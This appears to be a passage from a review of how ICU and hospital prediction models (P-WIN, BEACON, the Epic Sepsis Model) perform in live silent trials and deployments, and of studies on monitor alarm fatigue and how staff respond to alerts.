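Accuracy on the original notes did not reliably predict this behavior. OpenBioLLM, a medical model, was right about 82% of the patients, but its predicted risk moved in the expected direction only 55% of the time. For Phi4, a smaller general model, the figures were 28% and 73%. The test relies on a rule about which changes are harmful, and some of the rule's classifications are questionable. For example, it counts a systolic pressure of 120 to 139 as worse than one of 90 to 119, which is doubtful for ICU patients. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

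### Testing frequency as a hidden input

The constructed patients also differ from real ones because, apart from the signs that the researchers changed, their records show the measurement pattern of a patient who was doing well. A worried doctor orders more tests and doesn't wait for the usual time. A model can learn to associate extra tests at unusual times with death, even if no one has recorded the doctor's worry.

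*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examines how such habits affect 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review of research on daily rhythms, explains why the time of an order can predict death better than the test result. Hospitals usually collect routine samples early in the morning so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A test at another time suggests that the staff are worried about the patient.

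*Frequency of Vital Signs Monitoring and its Association with Mortality among Adults* shows the same pattern on a general ward in Uganda. Among patients with severe sepsis, each additional blood pressure measurement per day was associated with 2.5 times the odds of death, after adjustment for HIV, anemia and severity of illness. This is probably because nurses more often checked patients who looked worse than their recorded severity suggested, not because the measurements harmed anyone.

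Some developers use this information deliberately. The model in *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) counts the laboratory tests in the first 24 hours to capture the intensity of care. Other models get it less directly, through the time since the last measurement or a marker for missing values. The LSTMs that Pias and colleagues tested had such a marker, and their logistic regression used the number of measurements.

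A model that uses testing frequency can be more accurate on stored records but less useful at the bedside. If a patient's score is high because a doctor has just ordered five tests, that doctor learns little from the alert. It is more dangerous if a busy night shift takes fewer measurements and the model mistakes a patient who is getting worse for one nobody is worried about. Missing or old results can have a similar effect. In Bern, risk scores fell when the laboratory data became stale.

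### Removing measurements from the record

*Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (Pike, 2026) tested how much models depend on when and how often staff take measurements. The models predicted death in hospital 48 hours after ICU admission. The simplest used mainly the latest values, the second added trends and variability, and the third also included the timing and frequency of measurements. Pike trained them on 7,762 Boston patients and tested them on later Boston patients and on 43,878 eICU patients.

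Adding trends raised the AUROC in eICU from 0.790 to 0.819. Adding measurement patterns raised the Boston AUROC slightly further, from 0.870 to 0.876, but gave no clear benefit in eICU.

Pike's main measure was log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes increase it sharply. Predicting the average risk of 12.3% for every eICU patient would give a log loss of about 0.373. The model with trends scored 0.294, and the one with measurement patterns scored 0.295.

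Pike then removed measurements and recalculated every input. Deleting the last 12 hours of measurements raised log loss more than deleting the same number at random, so the timing of the deleted measurements mattered. The difference was 0.007 for the model with trends and 0.032 for the one with measurement patterns, or about 9% and 41% of each model's original advantage over predicting the average risk for every patient.

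Pike also trained models on some eICU hospitals and tested them on others. The table shows how adding measurement patterns changed log loss, in thousandths. A negative number means the patterns helped.

| Measurements available | No adaptation | Recalibrated | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −4.0 | | |
| Random half | −0.7 | −2.3 | −3.8 |
| Random quarter | +5.0 | −0.2 | −4.1 |
| All but the last 12 hours | +18.0 | +7.8 | |

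When only a quarter of the measurements remained, including their pattern made predictions worse. Retraining on records with the same share missing restored the benefit, so the sparser pattern was still informative. But the retrained model did worse on complete records, where log loss rose by 0.0035 after training on half of the measurements and by 0.0175 after training on a quarter. A hospital whose data feed fails only occasionally would therefore get worse predictions whenever the feed was working. Recalibration recovered less than retraining, and when the last 12 hours of data were missing, the simpler model without the pattern still predicted better.

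Another option is to combine both models' predictions. As measurements became scarcer, the best combination relied less on the model that used the pattern of measurements. The combination had a lower log loss than recalibrating that model alone, but a live system would have to detect how much data was missing and adjust the combination.

Training on varied hospitals also helped. Even models trained on only 7,762 eICU patients still benefited from measurement patterns when Pike tested them in Boston. Pike suggests that variety in measurement practices may matter more than the number of patients, although the databases also differ in other ways.

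Deleting measurements at random only roughly imitates how data go missing in a real ICU. Staff short of time would probably skip checks on patients who seem stable, and a failed laboratory connection would remove every blood result but leave the monitor readings intact. A hospital could delete its own data in these patterns to find out which failures its model can tolerate.

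## Accuracy measured live in hospital units

A hospital can also test a model on its current patients, using whatever data are available at the time. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines a silent trial as one that doesn't affect patient care. Alerts therefore can't distort the measured accuracy, but usual care still can. If the model correctly warns of a collapse and staff prevent it without seeing the warning, the warning counts as false. Once staff can see the alerts, the hospital learns how they respond but can't measure the model's accuracy as easily.

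### Differences between live and stored data

*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early live test of a model that estimates each new patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model ran silently for two months in 2019 at a Duke University hospital and scored 5,273 admissions across the whole hospital, not just the ICU. Of these admissions, 84 ended in death. The AUROC was 0.86, almost the same as the 0.87 on stored records from 2014 and 2015.

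The PPV fell further, from 12% on the stored records to 8.5% live at a sensitivity of 60%, so the number of false alerts per true one rose from about 7 to 11. This was probably because fewer patients died, 1.6% compared with 3.0%. That change alone would have lowered the PPV to about 7% if sensitivity and specificity had stayed the same.

The live test also exposed problems that a study of stored records wouldn't. The hospital had renamed many data fields since the training period, so the team had to match old names to new ones. The research and live systems also used different software versions. The database that supplied the model updated only once a night, so scores appeared 5 to 29 hours after admission. The AUROC doesn't reflect this delay, because the model used only data from before the admission order. A doctor reading the score the next morning would see an estimate that included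 nothing recorded since that order.

*Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) directly compared a model's results on live and stored data. The model predicts death or transfer to an ICU within 24 hours for patients on general wards. It scored 162,335 hospital stays twice, once live and once from stored records. The live system produced 12% more scores, the average score was higher (53 compared with 49 on a scale of 100), and the AUROC was slightly lower (0.817 compared with 0.825).

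They suggest that corrected and backdated entries explain part of the gap. If a nurse types a heart rate of 180 instead of 80 and fixes it ten minutes later, the live model has already scored the patient on 180, while the stored record contains only 80. A test on stored records also uses backdated vital signs before the live model would have had them, as it does with laboratory results stamped with the time of the blood draw. The loss in AUROC was small, but a higher average score probably means more alerts at any fixed threshold than a hospital would have expected from its stored records.

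### A silent trial in a children's ICU

The Philadelphia system, P-WIN, has had one of the most detailed silent trials in an ICU. From January to April 2026, Tweedy and colleagues ran it for 90 days on 1,005 patients, most of them children. It predicted emergencies such as resuscitation, not death. They excluded events in the first hour and repeat events within 24 hours of an earlier one, which left 99 events in 62 patients. They counted an event as detected if an alert came 1 to 24 hours before it.

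They compared P-WIN with a rule-based warning tool and a staff huddle, both of which the unit already used. At the huddle, held at 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., staff named the patients they thought were at high risk during the next shift.

| | P-WIN | Rule-based tool | Staff huddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events detected | 73% | 39% | 23% |
| Cardiac arrests detected | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| PPV per admission | 12% | 12% | 11% |
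| PPV per alert | 4% | 3% | 10% |
| Alerts per patient-day | 0.21 | 0.12 | Not reported |

P-WIN detected more events partly because it sent more alerts. At a higher threshold that matched the rule-based tool's alert burden, it still detected 61% of events and kept most of its advantage. The live results were close to those on stored records from 2021 and 2022, where the live threshold gave a sensitivity of 80%, a PPV per admission of 11% and 0.20 alerts per patient-day. With only 99 events, the fall in sensitivity from 80% to 73% could be due to chance.

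The comparison with P-WIN puts the huddles at a disadvantage. Staff acted on what they discussed, and any emergency they prevented was not counted, which lowered the huddles' measured sensitivity. Staff also used a broader idea of risk than P-WIN's list of events and might, for instance, name a child who was about to come off a ventilator. Even so, their warnings were right more than twice as often as P-WIN's alerts.

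P-WIN detected first events less often than later ones. It gave a timely alert before the first event in 36 of the 62 admissions (58%), compared with 73% of all events. The published totals imply that it detected nearly all of the other 37 events, which happened to patients who had already had one emergency. Staff would have been watching those patients closely anyway, so a warning could add most before a first emergency.

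The system's median warning time was 15 hours, partly because of how warnings were counted. Some patients stayed above the threshold for days and triggered an alert every 12 hours, as often as the software allowed. For these patients, the earliest alert in the 24 hours before an event always falls 12 to 24 hours ahead of it. Such a warning means the patient has been at high risk for a long time, but gives staff little idea of when the emergency will come.

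About 300 of the 1,132 admissions had at least one alert, judging from the PPV per admission. Tweedy and colleagues accept that a PPV of 4% per alert may be too low for messages that interrupt staff. They suggest showing moderate risks on a display or at huddles and sending messages only for the highest risks.

Calibration was moderate. The Brier skill score was 0.14, meaning the model's Brier score was 14% lower than if it had given every patient the average risk. A skill score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 is perfect. High estimates were too high and low ones too low. The test used one P-WIN score per admission, taken about two hours before the first event or, if there was no event, at a random time. About 5% of these scores came shortly before an emergency, a much larger share than among all the scores P-WIN produced, so the result doesn't show how well calibrated a typical score was.

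Tweedy and colleagues also tested a version with 12 variables instead of 550. It detected 69% of events with the same alert burden, and none of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. A hospital with unreliable data connections might prefer the smaller version because fewer inputs can go missing. The trial was too small to show whether P-WIN works equally well for all patients. P-WIN detected 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. This gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it is large enough to need a longer test.

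### The first hours of a stay

The events that P-WIN missed tended to happen early, at a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for the events it detected. It detected 80% of events that happened at least 16 hours into the stay. A new patient has few recorded readings and no trend, so a model has less data to use.

In an adult ICU in Bern, the BEACON system issued too many alerts in the first hour. BEACON predicts failure of the circulation or lungs and updates its estimates every five minutes. Staff could see its alerts because the unit was using them in one arm of a randomized trial. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a log of every score and alert over 114 days, covering 212 admissions.

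Doctors had complained of frequent alerts just after patients arrived. In the log, the first hour accounted for 16.5% of all alerts but only about 1% of the time that BEACON monitored patients (calculated from the number of five-minute records). These early alerts were about as common in patients who remained stable as in those who later developed organ failure, so they did little to distinguish the two groups. The hospital then stopped sending doctors any alerts from the first hour.

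This was a sensible change, since doctors are usually at the bedside of a new arrival, but it rules out an early warning for patients who deteriorate in that hour. Studies that leave out the first hour have the same gap. The revised version of Epic's sepsis model gives unreliable scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The threshold used there had a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients, which would fall to about 42% if the excluded cases counted as missed.

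### Old laboratory results and falling risk scores

In the Bern log, Noori and colleagues also found a fault that staff could not have seen at the bedside. BEACON's risk estimates should have been high in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, but they were much lower when the latest lactate result was old. They averaged 0.18 when the result was less than two hours old and 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old.

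BEACON's score depended partly on the timing of tests, which was a clue to doctors' concern, so it drifted down when nobody ordered a new lactate test. A doctor might mistake the lower score for a sign of recovery when it only meant that the data were old.

Some of the fall may have another cause, since patients who go a day without a lactate test probably look healthier than those tested every two hours, and their other readings may have been better too. But all of these patients were within eight hours of circulatory failure, so an average risk of 1% was far too low whatever the reason. An independent warning would be most useful for the patients whom staff test least.

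BEACON's developers had expected this kind of fault and tested for it before launch. They altered the stored test records so that measurements came at regular intervals, and accuracy hardly changed. However, they had labeled any time without a blood pressure or lactate measurement "ambiguous" and excluded it from training and testing. Laboratory results were likely to be old at those times. The test therefore covered the patients for whom the fault mattered least, although the live system had to score every patient.

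BEACON's definition of circulatory failure makes the fault harder to measure. It requires both a lactate above 2 millimoles per liter and either low blood pressure or drugs to support the circulation. If staff don't test a patient's lactate, the record may never show that the circulation failed, and a low score for that patient would look correct. The log therefore probably misses some of the worst cases.

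### Blood tests after an alert

Staff tested lactate within four hours after 74% of BEACON's alerts about the circulation, compared with 60% of randomly chosen moments without an alert in the same patients' stays. After adjustment for the time since the last test, the rate of testing was 1.84 times as high after an alert (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62).

Doctors may have ordered the test to check the alert, or a falling blood pressure may have both triggered the alert and worried the doctor, who would have ordered the test anyway. The comparison used moments from the same patients, which rules out differences between patients but not changes in one patient's condition. To find out whether the alerts prompted the tests, a hospital would have to withhold some alerts at random.

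If alerts lead to tests, they also affect the model's later scores. A patient with an alert gets a fresh lactate result, which keeps the score up to date and perhaps higher, while a patient without an alert may go untested, and the score falls further as the last result ages. This can't happen in a silent trial, where staff don't see the model's output, so a model could behave differently once they do.

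### Uneven accuracy between patients

BEACON ranked men by risk more accurately than it ranked women. The AUROC for circulatory failure was 0.87 for men and 0.81 for women, and the AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.89 for men and 0.87 for women. Age made a larger difference to the respiratory model, whose AUROC was 0.97 for patients under 50 but 0.82 for those aged 65 or older. Older ICU patients may be harder to rank because more of them are at high risk, but the study didn't test that.

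Only 64 of the 212 admissions were women, so the gap between the sexes is uncertain. The gap also varied widely over time. In one 18-day period it reached 0.31 for circulatory failure and triggered the researchers' built-in statistical warning, then shrank again. Noori and colleagues think the spike came from the small number of patients in each period. A hospital that checks many groups over short periods will get similar false alarms about its own model.

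Accuracy can also differ between phases of an illness. The same paper describes a small test in an ICU in Ho Chi Minh City, Vietnam, where 15 patients with tetanus wore a pulse sensor. A model used the shape of the pulse wave to predict whether the disease was becoming severe. Alerts became more frequent as patients got worse, but remained frequent while they recovered. Most of the training patients had been recorded only in their first five days in hospital, so the training data included few recoveries. At night, 40% of alerts were high-confidence, compared with 15% during the day, perhaps because routine daytime care disturbs the signal.

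The alerts in Vietnam went to a study doctor who was not treating the patients. This arrangement lies between a silent trial and normal use, because the doctor can judge each alert when it arrives but the judgment doesn't affect care. A study of 15 patients can reveal faults but is too small to estimate accuracy reliably.

### The Epic Sepsis Model in two versions

The most widely tested live model predicts sepsis throughout the hospital. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined its scores for 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and reported an AUROC of 0.63. The model sent alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Of the patients with sepsis,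 it flagged only 183 (7%) whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported much better accuracy for its sepsis prediction tool. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the difference came from how each side defined the start of sepsis, and Epic had used billing codes. The tool's first version also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score after a doctor had begun treatment. Kamran and colleagues found that its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, worse than chance, when they used only scores from before treatment.

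Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Three studies published in 2026 tested it on live data. Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, where staff saw the alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) also used hidden scores, from 31,951 stays at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the same area.

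| | Four health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff saw the alerts | Yes | No | No |
| Trained on local patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| AUROC per hospital stay | 0.82–0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| PPV per stay at about 60% sensitivity | 13–26% | 20% | 14.5% |
| AUROC per score | 0.75–0.85 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Period predicted by each score | 12 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours |

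The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had an AUROC per stay of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% when Wong and colleagues ran it silently on the same patients. The comparison may slightly overstate the improvement, because staff saw only the new version's alerts. A patient counted as having sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. However, Wong and colleagues found that the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the switch, and the silent tests in Boston, where alerts couldn't influence staff, gave similar results.

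Performance still depended on the hospital. The score needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the four hospital systems, so a threshold copied from one could produce far too many or too few alerts at another. The definition of sepsis also mattered. For the same patients at Mass General Brigham, the AUROC per stay ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three common definitions.

The second version also depends less on treatment that has already begun. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC for the main definition when they used only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics. The AUROC fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors often order that test when they first suspect sepsis, so the model is still weaker at finding patients whose sepsis doctors don't yet suspect.

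### Why accuracy per stay looks better

The gap between the two AUROC rows in the table is widest at Tufts. To calculate the per-stay AUROC, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This method ignores false alerts that came more than eight hours before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays (a median of 5 hours, compared with nearly 7 days), so they had less time to trigger a false alert. Both effects make the model look better than it would to a nurse judging each alert as it appears.

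To calculate the PPV per score, they checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, compared with about 6 when they counted stays. Wong and colleagues used a 12-hour period and found a similar PPV of 3% to 5% for scores above the threshold. The AUROC was much lower at Tufts than at Mass General Brigham, possibly because of the lack of local training or differences in the calculation, but the studies don't show which.

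Tuttle and colleagues then simulated an eight-hour pause after each alert, and the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance. Alerts were most common in the first two hours of a stay, and one that came too early to count as correct could block a later one that would have been in time. P-WIN's 12-hour pause was less likely to cause this problem in its trial, because an alert counted as correct up to 24 hours before an event. A hospital that wants warnings only a few hours ahead should therefore test the model with the pause switched on.

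Only Dutta and colleagues report separate results for the ICU. When they tested each score's ability to predict sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in ICUs. They explain that an emergency department sees everyone from people with sprained ankles to people in shock, who are easy to tell apart, while nearly all ICU patients have abnormal readings and a high risk. The same probably applies to predictions of other events, including death. An ICU that relied on the AUROC of 0.84 for all units combined would overestimate how well the scores rank its patients by risk.

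## Observations of alarm load and staff response

ICU staff who receive predictive alerts already hear alarms from monitors, ventilators and drug pumps all day. These alarms have been in use for decades, so researchers know more about how staff respond to them than about how they respond to alerts from a model.

### How many alarms an ICU produces

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult ICUs in San Francisco, with 77 beds in total, for 31 days in 2013. They counted 2.56 million alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day. Including the silent messages, the figure would be about 1,250.

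*Alarm Management in Provisional COVID-19 Intensive Care Units* (Wunderlich, Frey and colleagues, 2024) reports 122 alarms per bed per day in two ordinary Berlin ICUs during the winter of 2020–21, and 151 in two temporary COVID-19 units. About 11 of the 122 were red alarms, which signal events that could be life-threatening. At 122 per bed, a 20-bed unit would average one alarm every 35 seconds. Staff heard more than that, because the logs left out alarms from ventilators, dialysis machines and drug pumps.

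Estimates of how many alarms are false vary even more than the counts. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites one study in which 15.3% of alarms were false and another in which only 16.9% were properly triggered.

Much of this disagreement about false alarm rates is about definitions. An alarm is invalid if the monitor has misread the patient, for example because a sensor has slipped. It is valid but nonactionable if the reading is correct and nobody needs to do anything. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video to classify 1,014 alarms in a children's ICU. About 76% were valid, but only 13% were actionable, so the false alarm rate was 24% if only invalid alarms count as false and 87% if nonactionable alarms count too. On a general ward in the same hospital,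 39% of alarms were valid and 1% were actionable.

Researchers also disagree about what "actionable" means. Bonafide and colleagues include alarms that led to a bedside consultation and alarms that staff should have acted on but didn't. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues, 2025) counts only alarms followed within a set time by a treatment, such as a change in drug dose or oxygen. If a nurse calls a doctor to the bedside and they decide to wait, the alarm is actionable under the first definition but not the second. Klopfenstein and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fewer than 23% of ICU alarms were actionable.

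Drew and colleagues found that 88.8% of 12,671 alarms for six abnormal heart rhythms were false. This rate is often cited, but it does not cover other kinds of alarm. Even a true alarm may need no response. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Alarm load also depends on monitor settings. The San Francisco hospital had set its monitors to beep for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, although the manufacturer's default was a silent message. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a half-minute delay would have prevented most of them. *From perception to response*, a review of wearable monitors for hospital wards, describes a system that waited at least 14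 minutes before reporting an abnormal reading. The system sent a median of 4.5 alerts per patient-day, but 90% of its alerts concerned technical problems rather than the patient.

### Whether more alarms slow the response

Bonafide and colleagues also used video to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They recorded 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in the ICU and half on the ward. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They also counted the nonactionable alarms from the same child in the two hours before that alarm. The table shows response times in minutes.

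| Nonactionable alarms in previous two hours | ICU, half answered within | ICU, three quarters answered within | Ward, half answered within | Ward, three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In the ICU, responses slowed with each increase in the number of earlier alarms. On the ward, the median response time was no longer after 80 alarms than after a few, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or more. Perhaps nurses still went quickly to some of these children and had stopped responding to others.

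The pattern fits alarm fatigue, but there are other explanations. The busiest ICU group contained only 27 alarms, and the study was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the child's illness. A nurse may also have learned that one child's monitor sounds whenever the child wriggles. The nurse might then reasonably respond slowly to that monitor but still respond quickly to others.

A larger study by the same group found no effect of recent alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) summarizes the results, from 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit. After adjustment for other factors, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. The median response took 10.4 minutes, but only 50 of 11,745 alarms (0.4%) were actionable. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms.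 For the actionable alarms, the average was under one minute, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

Most of the slow responses were therefore to alarms that could wait. The nurses seem to have guessed well which alarms mattered, probably from the type of alarm and what they knew about the child. But an average over 50 alarms could hide one dangerous delay. Longer-term exposure to alarms may also matter more than exposure in the past two hours. Nurses with less than a year's experience responded in 4.4 minutes, compared with 8.8 for the others. The others may have been slower because fatigue builds up over years, or because experienced nurses are better at recognizing harmless alarms.

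Workload had a clearer effect. Nurses with one patient responded in 3.5 minutes, compared with 10.6 minutes for those with more than two. An ICU nurse usually has one or two patients, so delays in an ICU are probably shorter than the ward times.

Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, measured how long staff took to confirm 396,011 monitor alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for milder ones. The two busier departments had about 120 alarms an hour. By the study's estimates, another 120 an hour would add about one second to the median for severe alarms and 25 seconds for milder ones. These times are much shorter than those in Philadelphia, probably because they include alarms that sounded while staff were beside the patient. Staff only have to press a button to confirm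 an alarm, so a fast confirmation doesn't show that anyone examined the patient.

In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), observers in two Israeli ICUs recorded whether staff visibly reacted to relevant monitor alarms, counting even a raised head as a reaction. Staff reacted to 65% of these alarms in the children's unit and 50% in the adult unit.

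Staff also dismiss many alerts from health-record software. *Veritas-RPM* (2026), a paper on monitoring patients at home, cites override rates above 90% in some settings. The Duke ward nurses similarly ignored 86% of their alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because if only 5% of alerts need action, a clinician with perfect judgment would override 95% of them. It would be evidence of fatigue if staff overrode a larger share of the useful alerts as the total number rose.

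### Reported fatigue and patient harm

Surveys of alarm fatigue usually measure how staff feel about alarms and how they think they respond, rather than how long they take to respond. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, found that researchers have no agreed definition of alarm fatigue.

In *Barriers to managing clinical alarms in intensive care units*, a Brazilian survey, 28 of 33 nurses said that frequent false alarms reduced attention or response. In the Swedish interviews, a nurse with eight years' experience compared the alarms to "the boy who cried wolf", and another described mental exhaustion when there was too much beeping. Some colleagues thought that staff still reacted quickly to the most severe alarms, which fits the median response time of 11 seconds.

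Reported alarm fatigue doesn't closely follow exposure to alarms. Among 70 German nurses in *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. In Berlin, staff in the COVID-19 units reported more fatigue than staff in the ordinary ICUs. They faced more alarms, but they also had less ICU experience, saw many patients die, and had to put on protective equipment before entering a room to silence an alarm.

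The evidence linking alarm fatigue to patient harm comes mainly from incident reports. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites 98 alarm-related events, including 80 deaths, reported between January 2009 and June 2012 by the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. The true number could be ten times higher. Ron and colleagues cite a US Food and Drug Administration count of more than 500 alarm-related deaths in five years. Neither count measures how often alarms lead to harm, and "alarm-related" can also include events in which a device was broken or someone had turned an alarm off.

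Drew and colleagues describe a patient whose monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death. The case is good evidence that staff can miss alarms with fatal results, but it doesn't show how many deaths a unit would prevent by reducing alarms. Klopfenstein and colleagues note that researchers don't yet know whether reducing nonactionable alarms reduces fatigue.

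### Why predictive alerts are a different problem

Predictive alerts are much rarer than monitor alarms. At the rate of the Philadelphia P-WIN system, a 20-bed unit would get about four alerts a day, compared with about 2,400 monitor alarms at the Berlin rate. Four alerts a day are unlikely to tire staff by their number alone, although they add to the existing alarms.

AI warnings that a patient may die are harder to check than bedside alarms. A nurse who answers an oxygen alarm can often see within seconds that the sensor has come off. When an alert warns that a patient may die within 48 hours, there may be nothing to see, and the nurse has to go through blood results, drug doses and notes to decide whether it is plausible. If each check takes five minutes and 4% of alerts come before an emergency, as in Philadelphia, staff would spend about two hours on checks for each true alert.

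Staff also get less feedback from predictive alerts. A nurse finds out almost at once whether a monitor alarm was false, and can learn over many shifts which alarms to trust. The outcome after a mortality alert may come days later, during someone else's shift, and a patient's survival doesn't prove the alert wrong. The skill that let Philadelphia nurses reach actionable alarms in under a minute may therefore develop slowly for predictive alerts, especially if every message looks the same.

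The monitor studies support a general concern that staff learn to discount warnings that seldom matter, but the response times they measured don't apply to predictive systems. A direct test would track how staff respond to a predictive system over months. The rate of lactate tests after alerts in Bern covers the whole period of the log, so it can't show whether staff responded less over time. *Exploring the Relationship Between Continuously Monitored Vital Signs, Clinical Deterioration* compares a ward deterioration score, which was at an alarming level 0.5% of the time, with the actions staff recorded for 1,529 patients. Such data can show whether actions coincided with high scores, but not whether the scores prompted them.

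To detect alarm fatigue, a hospital could track the share of alerts that staff act on each month. It would need separate figures for alerts that proved right and those that proved wrong, since staff may also respond less when the model becomes less accurate.

### Organizing the response

Hospitals have tried several ways to make alarms more manageable, and adjusting thresholds is the most studied. In the Israeli hospital, only doctors could set alarm limits until Ron and colleagues trained nurses to do it. Most nurses felt more confident after the training, but behavior changed little. Staff responded in any way to 69% of alarms in the children's ICU, up from 65%, and to 50% in the adult ICU, the same as before.

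*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies of alarm management in ICUs. In one, moving the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15% cut nonactionable alarms by up to 43%. In another, alarms became more frequent after staff tailored the limits to each patient. The review also cites a meta-analysis that found only a small overall effect on the number of alarms. Few of the nine studies measured patient outcomes, so a reduction in alarms doesn't necessarily mean that patients were safer.

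Changing the alarm settings for a whole unit may not be enough. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports on a pilot project that added a ten-second delay to oxygen alarms and turned off several rhythm alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, training modestly increased the share of alarms that ICU nurses handled effectively, from 39% to 47%.

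Adjusting a mortality model's alarm threshold for one patient is riskier than adjusting a heart-rate limit. A nurse can raise the heart-rate limit for a patient whose pulse is always fast and still get alarms for low oxygen. A mortality score combines many problems in one number, so raising its threshold because of a known heart condition could also prevent an alarm for a new infection.

Sending warnings to a phone or watch helps only if the message is informative. In the first Philadelphia video study, most alarms sent the nurse a text message, but it contained only the room number and the word "monitor". *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a smartwatch aid for nurses in a simulated unit. The median response time to actionable alarms fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes. Nurses also responded faster to nonactionable alarms, so part of the gain may have come from making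 all alarms easier to check rather than from helping nurses prioritize. A simulation also can't show whether nurses would still look at the watch after six months.

Another option is to send alerts to a remote reviewer or to the charge nurse, who runs the shift. This is impractical for raw monitor alarms, which would arrive every 35 seconds from a 20-bed unit, but feasible for predictive alerts. At five minutes each, reviewing the 20 or so daily alerts from the 96-bed Philadelphia unit would take less than two hours. The bedside nurse would be interrupted less, but the review adds a delay, and a remote reviewer can't see how the patient looks. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses an alert, the bedside nurse may never know about it.

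Sending alarms to a named person would at least make responsibility clear. The Swedish emergency departments had central monitor screens but nobody assigned to watch them. Almost everyone interviewed thought the whole team was responsible for alarms, and one doctor said that staff sometimes ignore them because they assume someone else will respond. Passive displays also have no named recipient. In the Berlin COVID-19 units, only the nurses' room had a central display, so staff elsewhere left patients' doors ajar or put loudspeakers in the corridor to hear the alarms.

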